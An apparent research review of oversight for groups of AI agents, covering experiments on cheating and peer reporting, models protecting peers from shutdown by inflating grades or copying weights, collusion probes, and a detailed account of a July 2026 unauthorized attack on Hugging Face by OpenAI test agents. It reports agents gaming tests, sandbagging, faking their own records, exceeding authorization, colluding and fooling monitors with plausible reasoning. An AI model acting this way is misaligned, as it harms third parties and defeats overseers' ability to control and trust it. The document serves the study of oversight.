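The experiments have other limits. Most began with a planted cheat, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. The choice of planted cheat affected the results, since 48 of 84 agents copied one written by another agent but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, which is unusual because honest agents fail through no fault of their own. Seeing honest teammates fail increased cheating even when no cheat was in view.

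The evidence on warnings in large networks is limited, despite the number of agents. The figures of 12 and 30 percent each cover 764 agents in only four networks, and agents in the same network influence one another. Both figures also come from a single programming problem, and no agent cheated on a second one.

### Which agents report a colleague

The warnings in those networks came from agents that the experimenter had planted to give them. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, provide evidence on whether ordinary agents speak up. They ran 420 teams of three agents on similar programming tasks with one contradictory test, and told the agents that three earlier attempts had failed. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth teammate wrote nothing in the team chat. In the rest, it wrote either that it had cheated and that everyone does it,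 or that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all models, the cheating teammate raised the cheating rate only from 62.9 to 66.2 percent, and the honest one lowered it to 55.7 percent. The effects are small partly because several models always or never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually written the expected answer into its code before the teammate posted, and it never opened the message. DeepSeek was more often still undecided when the teammate posted, and its cheating rate changed a great deal in both directions. An honest example can therefore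 help, but only if it reaches the agents before they commit to an approach.

Ozer and colleagues then checked whether the agents' final reports to the user mentioned that the teammate had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 90 to 97 percent of reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87 percent, and the other five models in 0 to 20 percent. The two Claude models were also the only two that never cheated. This is a problem for peer checking, because in a group built on a model that tends to cheat, the agents that see cheating are also likely to leave it out of their reports. A mixed group, or a supervisor built on a model known to report cheating, would avoid this.

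Half of the teams had also read that a human auditor reviewed the chat. This notice hardly changed the reporting rate, which was 31 percent with it and 29 percent without. The share of agents who discussed their own tasks, which the instructions forbade, rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percent with the notice. Most of these posts pointed out the contradictory test, and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to appeal to.

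Agents rarely confronted one another directly. In the teams with a cheating teammate, 332 agents read its message, but only two replied and urged it to tell its user. The ban on discussing tasks probably discouraged others from replying. Still, so few replies are a reason to doubt that a quarter of a real group would post warnings, as the planted agents did in Vaid's networks.

More witnesses should make a report more likely if they decide independently, but copies of one model probably don't decide independently. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) studies agents that learn by trial and error whether to report. It concludes that more witnesses help once agents have begun to report, but that when all the agents learn a single shared policy, more witnesses also make it harder for a silent group to start reporting. Adding audits later may not be enough to teach such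 a group to report.

Reporting also works only if someone reads the reports and has the power to act on them. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* describes an experiment in which 100 agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. Some of them complained about fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued. Nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, and the agents had no tool for removing a fraudulent submission.

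### Training that rewards the whole group

How developers train agents may also affect whether they report. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. Every member received the same reward, based on the group's result.

As training went on, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in three scenarios that invited serious misconduct. At every stage of training, no agent seized control from people or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of those playing an engineer refused to sign a doctored safety report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell people what was happening, and reporting did not recover. In the safety report scenario,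 reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

Zarov and colleagues call this "insularity" and suspect that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting outside the group, though they did not test that explanation. If they are right, a group can get better at checking its own work while telling people less about serious problems. The number of peer reviews would then be a poor measure of oversight, and the company would also need to stage incidents to see whether any agent reports them.

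### Reviewers that protect the agents they grade

An agent may also stay silent or give a false grade to protect another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios, a model graded another agent's work, which deserved a low grade, and a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, the model managed files on a server that stored the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent. It only learned about their past interactions, for example from a company file.

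All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown setting, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they expected people to be watching. They did this more often when the two agents had worked well together, but they still did it sometimes when the record described the other agent as uncooperative. The highest rate was 99 percent, for one combination of model and scenario, and most rates were probably much lower.

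*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested five of the models in the scenarios that had shown the clearest effects. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most cases but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, they also got different results from before, possibly because Google had updated the model.

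According to Fortune, the original researchers suggested that the models' behavior came from either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or a kind of solidarity among AI systems. The replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This fits a general reluctance to cause harm better than loyalty to other AI systems, though the models gave false grades whatever their motive.

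The result resembles the collusion in Tirole's model, but without the bribe. It affects a central supervisor as much as a peer, since either may have to grade an agent. The company can reduce the effect by not telling the reviewer who did the work or what a low grade leads to. Ordinary software could suspend an agent when its scores fall below a limit that the reviewer doesn't know. Using reviewers with no memory of the agents they check should also help, since a good past relationship with an agent strengthened the effect. None of these experiments measured how well these steps work.

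The risk is probably smaller in everyday code review, where a rejected change only goes back to its author for repair, than when a model has to decide whether to suspend another agent. Some Claude models openly refused such tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal also obstructs oversight, but people can see it and take over, while an inflated score may go unnoticed. Fortune reports that some models graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and changed the scores when they did not. A company that tests its reviewers therefore has to make the tests look like ordinary work.

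### A written rule and an enforced one

The agents in these experiments broke rules stated plainly in their instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitoring and penalties from outside the group work better than a written rule.

The experiment used a market in which two AI-run firms repeatedly choose how much of several products to make, and the price of each product falls as its total output rises. The firms can earn more by dividing the products between them. Suppose there are two products, each costs nothing to make, and each sells for 100 minus the total quantity of it on the market. If both firms sell both products, and each chooses the quantities that earn it the most given the other's choices, the price of each product is about 33 and each firm earns about 2,222. If each firm makes a different one of the two products, the price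 rises to 50 and each firm earns 2,500. The firms can divide the products this way without sending each other messages.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, running each one 90 times. The runs covered three pairs of firms on the same model and three pairs on different models.

- **No governance:** the firms simply pursued profit.
- **Written rule:** each firm's instructions also contained a fixed set of rules against collusion.
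- **Outside enforcement:** a public document listed the possible violations, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. One program, called the Oracle, looked for signs of collusion in the market results. Another, called the Controller, applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither changed the firms' decisions directly.

The researchers assigned each run a collusion tier based on how far the firms specialized in different products and how concentrated the sales of each product became. Without governance, the average tier was 3.1, and half of the runs showed severe collusion. With outside enforcement, the average tier fell to 1.8, and 5 of 90 runs (5.6 percent) showed severe collusion. The written rule brought no reliable improvement.

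This is good evidence that a prohibition in a prompt is weak when breaking it is profitable, and that consequences can change what agents do. The size of the improvement is less certain because the Oracle and the tiers both rely on market results. A firm that learned to avoid the patterns the Oracle penalizes would also score better, even if it still limited competition in another way.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the enforcement mattered, because it introduced monitoring, penalties and public rules together. The oversight was central, and the experiment didn't test a faulty Oracle or have the firms police each other. Markets are a favorable case for central oversight because prices and quantities are public and easy to measure, unlike a hidden backdoor.

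### Detecting collusion inside the models

Market results can reveal collusion without anyone reading the firms' messages. In other settings, a monitor may have little evidence if the agents don't mention their arrangement in their messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for signs of collusion in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. The work, mostly from the University of Oxford, gained attention after OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

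The method uses a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to score how closely each agent's activations resemble those of agents known to be colluding. The monitor then combines these scores, for instance by taking the highest or by checking whether two agents' scores stand apart from the rest.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committees of four agents in which two had instructions to steer the vote secretly. They then tested the probes, without further training, on a card game in which two of the players secretly shared information through ordinary table talk, and on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

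On the card game, the best method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1. AI monitors that read the conversation did much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when asked to look for suspicious behavior.

The other six tasks were harder. With a threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest runs, the best method for one of the larger models caught 38 percent of colluding runs. At those rates, if the company checked 1,000 group discussions and five involved collusion, the monitor would catch about two of the five and raise about ten false alarms. This estimate is rough because the test included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

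The probes were also unreliable when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, two agents approved or rejected each other's work but couldn't exchange enough information to check it properly. Rose and colleagues classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusion, and the agents' written reasoning revealed it in only two. The five ways of combining scores reached AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, so some were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly instead of colluding, in which case there was less collusion for the probes to detect.

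*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers an explanation. In the original training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They also trained new probes, including one that learned only from agents that had all read the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude.

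| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original type of probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Models trained to have the goal, with no instruction at all | 0.995 |

The original type of probe could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused. Including refusers in the training seemed to fix this, but most of that success also came from information in the prompt. A weaker signal remained after the instruction was removed, so the activations seem to carry some information about an agent's decision. The last result is encouraging for detecting hidden goals that a model acquired in training, though the probe may have picked up some other trace of that training.

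Used as a monitor, the probe trained on free choices caught 45 percent of collusion attempts before the committee voted, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. AI judges that read the conversation caught 10 to 25 percent. Better reading would help the judges only to a limited extent, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's secret choice before the vote. A simple rule that flagged anyone who had voted for the secret choice scored 0.99, but it could be applied only after the committee had made its decision.

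Probes need the activations of every agent they monitor. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone running an open model can record them. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't, so the developer would have to run the probes. Agents can't probe one another by reading messages, so in practice a central monitor runs the probe. The probe gives the monitor information that peer reviewers lack, and because it is a fixed calculation, it has no past relationship with the agents it scores. It can still lose accuracy when conditions change. Both teams cite work by Das and colleagues in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders once the colluders knew about it.

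## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack or to work together. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' conduct, using their messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other account, OpenAI's technical report, covers the security failures and the company's response.

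### From separate tests to a joint attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task could only give up or cheat, and these agents rarely gave up.

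On July 8, one of the agents left a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found it and replied, and the service became a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

The agents kept going because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They expected a strict supervisor, but the task was impossible to pass honestly,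 so they tried to defeat the supervisor instead of following the rules.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The agents got into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data.

### Who joined and who objected

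Every agent on the board could see what the others were doing, so any of them could have objected or raised the alarm. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of them joined it, some perhaps only briefly. The share taking part had been about 20 percent until one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked.

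Many of them recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted in its reasoning that breaking into outside systems was not part of its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a cheat once they saw that a teammate had gotten away with it.

Neither account gives the number of refusals. At most 53 of the 533 agents did not take part, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes others that withdrew and mentions some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The table shows what happened after five objections from the two accounts.

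| What an agent objected to | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The attack as a whole | It stayed out, and the others carried on |
| Restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers | It avoided this but kept using the credentials |
| Emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked system to ask for access | The agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea, and the attack continued |
| Running code on Hugging Face's systems | Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent went ahead |
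| A private key left visible in a log | It asked the board for urgent containment but told no person |

The veto of the email is the clearest case of one agent restraining another. It worked because the agent that proposed the email asked for consent first and accepted the answer, and it ruled out only that one tactic. The vetoing agent had the same name, 38148C, as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the servers.

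Wijk and colleagues searched all of the agents' records and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, others saw no easy way to reach anyone, and none looked for a way.

A single report might have been enough to end the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25 percent chance of alerting a person, there would have been a 95 percent chance that at least one did. But most of the agents were copies of one model, so their decisions may not have been independent, and 1,200 agents may have protected OpenAI little better than a few.

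The incident is still not a fair test of peer review. About 95 percent of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of them had the same weaknesses. They also shared an incentive to cheat, and no agent had the job of checking another or the power to stop it. A company that assigns two reviewers to each change and lets either one veto it would have a very different system.

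The 90 percent figure also describes an unusual set of agents. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board, and an agent that read it once and left would not be among the 533. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and believes this training carried over to unauthorized cooperation. The case is good evidence against relying on agents to report misconduct on their own initiative, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with an explicit duty to report and a channel for doing so.

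### Leaders and rules among the agents

OpenAI had given none of these agents authority over the others, but some acted as coordinators. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

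Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into areas of work. Some coordinators used recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget, but gave in when others urged it to sacrifice its run.

A company that sets up its agents as equals therefore can't assume they will stay equal. If reviewers can talk freely to the agents they check, one influential agent might steer many reviews without any formal power. The company would have to watch which agents give instructions to which others, as well as how many agents approve each change.

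The agents also developed their own rules. They could post a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to block a plan, and some shared files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13.

The fault-tolerance literature recommends these tools, but here they protected the group's project from mistakes and impostors and did nothing to protect the company's rules. One agent that had gained access to a cloud service noted that the board had not forbidden using it outside Hugging Face, and took this as permission to look around. It had started to treat the other agents as the authority on what was allowed.

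Nothing enforced the agents' own rules either. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. Other agents ignored requests to pause. For a veto to protect anyone, the system has to block each change until a separate reviewer approves it.

Neither the agents nor a supervisor decided to end the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that a later analysis ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but don't know why. Activity fell sharply, but because so many ordinary agents stopped too, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

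### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's central monitoring had detected warning signs before the attack. Agents had been using an earlier message board during training since May, and had found ways to reach the internet. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or see its importance |
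| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken control of the software package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
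| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in on July 20 |

OpenAI thus learned of its agents' role nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The July 19 alert was set off by agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face only when it investigated.

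The June 27 warning is the most revealing. A monitor raised an alert, and the people who investigated it found agents using a message board that should not have existed, but they let the run continue. About a week later, the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident still did not understand the board's significance. A tree of supervising models could fail in the same way.

After the first board was erased, agents used a different method to build a new one within two days of the rebuild. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the first board existed, and erasing the board could not undo that training.

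### Safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. Other safeguards did not cover this kind of work. The company later estimated what the missing safeguards would have done.

| Safeguard | During the tests | OpenAI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Off | Would have flagged the high-risk answers as unsafe |
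| The instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's products | Not used | Cut the tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1 percent of its earlier level |
| "Auto-review", a second model that checks risky actions before they run | Not used | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

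We can learn little about oversight from the filters. ExploitGym tasks require agents to break into software, so a filter that blocks hacking would stop the assigned work along with the violations. A useful supervisor has to recognize when an agent moves from its permitted target to someone else's servers.

The second estimate is the most striking, a more than hundredfold reduction. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the tendency "can" drop this far, which suggests a favorable case more than an average. OpenAI also changed the model's instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot judge how much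 of the improvement came from telling agents to stay within bounds.

A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven, but the real effect could be much larger or smaller. With fewer agents looking for a way in, perhaps none would have found one, and the attack would never have spread. But one success shared on a message board was enough to bring in hundreds of other agents. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal that risk.

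Auto-review is closer to the single supervisor in the example of 100 coding agents, because it can stop an action before it happens. Flagging most of the dangerous actions in a run might be enough to block an attack that needs many steps. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or the rate of false alarms. The reviewer checks only actions that need special permission, and an agent may do some harm without asking for permission.

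The estimate for the monitor that reads reasoning is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating and about finding one another. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. However, the estimate applies to OpenAI's current system, which the company made better at finding this kind of behavior during its investigation, using what it had learned from the attack. A monitor will usually do better on a case its designers have studied than on a new one, and agents that wrote less openly would be harder to catch.

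An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have applied to the June 27 run only if the alert had counted as severe enough. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown if nobody responds.

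The attack shows how much central supervision depends on complete coverage. OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring, but agents that fell outside it had no working overseer. The attack does not show that a well-placed supervisor would have failed, because none was reading these agents' work. Better isolation alone is unlikely to make up for gaps in monitoring. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes.

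### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI's estimates need outside confirmation, which the investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not provide. The investigation covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, all about what the agents did and why. It did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own response, the origins of the behavior in training, the message boards in May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

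OpenAI also had considerable control over the report. It could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The investigators could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records.

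Critics argued that work done on these terms should not count as independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and would decide whether to let outsiders in next time. Some thought the investigators should have refused to continue without the records from before July, when agents first learned to cooperate.

Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

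The investigators also obtained more evidence than the original terms provided. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied a selected set of records that covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, the company invited them back twice and provided about 1,200 more records, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection. Some agents had altered records of their own actions, but the changes the investigators found were small and easy to notice.

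The findings about the agents' conduct rest on nearly complete records for July 7 to 13, and many of these findings are embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI's limits probably narrowed the questions more than they distorted the answers. Only OpenAI has estimated what its safeguards would have prevented, and outsiders would need the prompts, test runs and false alarm rates to check those estimates.

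## What deployed supervisors and auditors catch and cost

OpenAI's estimates are for monitors that were not running on those tests. Companies that do run monitors have started to publish how much agent activity the monitors read, how often they flag something, and how much work they pass on to people. These figures are easier to judge alongside a calculation of how much activity there is to read.

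### How the reading grows with the group

Suppose each agent in the company produces one transcript a day, a full record of its messages, reasoning and actions.

| Design | Readings, 100 agents | Readings, 1,000 agents | Load on each reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 100 | 1,000 | 100 or 1,000 transcripts |
| Three reviewers per transcript | 300 | 3,000 | 3 transcripts |
| Every agent reviews every other | 9,900 | 999,000 | 99 or 999 transcripts |
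| Tree, ten agents per supervisor | 100, plus 10 summaries | 1,000, plus 110 summaries | 10 transcripts or summaries |

The tree needs 11 supervisors for 100 agents and 111 for 1,000. It keeps each supervisor's load constant as the group grows, but supervisors above the first level see only summaries. If two changes by different agents are dangerous only in combination, the chance that the same first-level supervisor reads both is 9 percent with 100 agents and 0.9 percent with 1,000. If three randomly chosen reviewers read each transcript instead, the chance that one of them reads both changes is about the same.

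Delay also grows with the number of agents. At five minutes per transcript, a lone supervisor needs a little over eight hours for 100 agents and three and a half days for 1,000. The company could run ten copies of the supervisor in parallel, but then no copy would read every transcript. A three-level tree would finish 1,000 agents in two and a half hours at the same speed. Slow review has already caused trouble. Webull reports a case from Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

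A monitor that reads a whole transcript can still miss a violation in it. In tests for Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitor flagged 87 percent of runs on a set of 20 hard cases. The rate fell to 63 percent when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the violation, and to 32 percent when another 200,000 also came after it. In practice, Anthropic runs the monitor many times along each transcript, which should reduce the effect of later text but gives the monitor more to read. On another set of test cases, the monitor still caught 87 percent after 400,000 tokens of harmless activity, so the loss depends heavily on the case.

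### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a rare case in which the cost of reading agents' records closely is public. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol over six days. Many of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and OpenAI raised their reading limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Their analysis agents, often organized in trees of sub-agents, searched the full set twelve times for different kinds of behavior, such as tampering with transcripts or trying to alert people.

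That comes to about $300 per transcript, including the analysis of the message board. At this price, one supervisor for 1,000 agents would cost $300,000 a day, three reviewers per transcript $900,000, and having every agent review every other about $300 million. Routine monitoring should cost far less, because it usually involves shorter records and doesn't require searching them twelve times. At $3 per transcript, having every agent review every other would still cost about $3 million a day, compared with $9,000 for three reviewers and $3,000 for one supervisor.

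Human review soon became the bottleneck. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators lacked the time to make much use of the results from three of the twelve searches. They checked samples by hand, but short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

Some of those conclusions were wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had been faking the record of their own commands. A later search found this in at least 96 transcripts but still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

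Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators worry that other summaries were also too charitable, or that they made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was.

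Klain (2026) points out in *Confidently Incorrect*, a software tester's commentary, that Anthropic measured a similar effect in its own incident review. Anthropic had used AI to review more than 140,000 transcripts, and the review missed a case of the very behavior it was meant to find. The agent's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the systems the agent was attacking as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when given that reasoning, compared with about 50 percent when given only the actions and their results.

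This complicates the case for monitors that read agents' reasoning. Such a monitor would probably have helped OpenAI, whose agents wrote openly about cheating, but it can do worse than a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning when an agent gives a plausible excuse. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the verdicts differ, though this would roughly double how much the monitor has to read.

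The investigators could not rule out that their analysis agents had deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the unauthorized cooperation, and they thought reading about it might make the model more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Repeating some of the work with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though models from different developers also share many errors. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but no person could have read that much in the time available.

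### Error rates when AI audits AI

The investigators had no answer key for counting their agents' errors, but *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used human labels as one. METR had collected transcripts of AI models working on its test tasks, and people had labeled the misbehavior in some of them. Hall and Thompson gave these transcripts to five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the models' verdicts with the labels. They added a second set of transcripts, which shows risky behavior by agents working for real users.

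OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, with the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the best auditors caught about 98 percent of the reward hacking and 71 to 81 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had rewritten the function that graded its work so that it always gave full marks.

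Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. A company can at least see when a supervisor refuses to work and replace it.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using such auditors on a large group. An auditor with these error rates would raise about five false alarms a day in the 100-agent company and about 50 a day with 1,000 agents. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of the 22 models tested on 3,010 cases.

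Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company has to catch almost every violation, but are very useful for estimating how common violations are. The estimate works because a company can correct for known error rates. If an auditor flags a share *f* of transcripts, catches a share *d* of violations and wrongly flags a share *a* of proper work, the true share of violations is

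(*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

If an auditor with *d* = 0.98 and *a* = 0.05 flags 6.86 percent of transcripts, the flags therefore imply a true violation rate of 2 percent. When violations are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false alarm rate were 6 percent instead of 5, the same flags would imply a true rate of only 0.9 percent.

The test is also a limited guide to real oversight. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. People's labels served as the right answers, so a violation that the labelers overlooked would not count as a miss.

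### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one AI agent supervising another in a small real business. A Claude model called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from the company Andon Labs. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave a discount to any employee who pressed for one. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash and ask it to approve financial decisions.

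Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of a sale. The manager denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It mainly restricted discounts, the obvious problem in the first phase, and much of the generosity continued in other forms.

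The shop became profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. The agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", though better prompts later stopped this.

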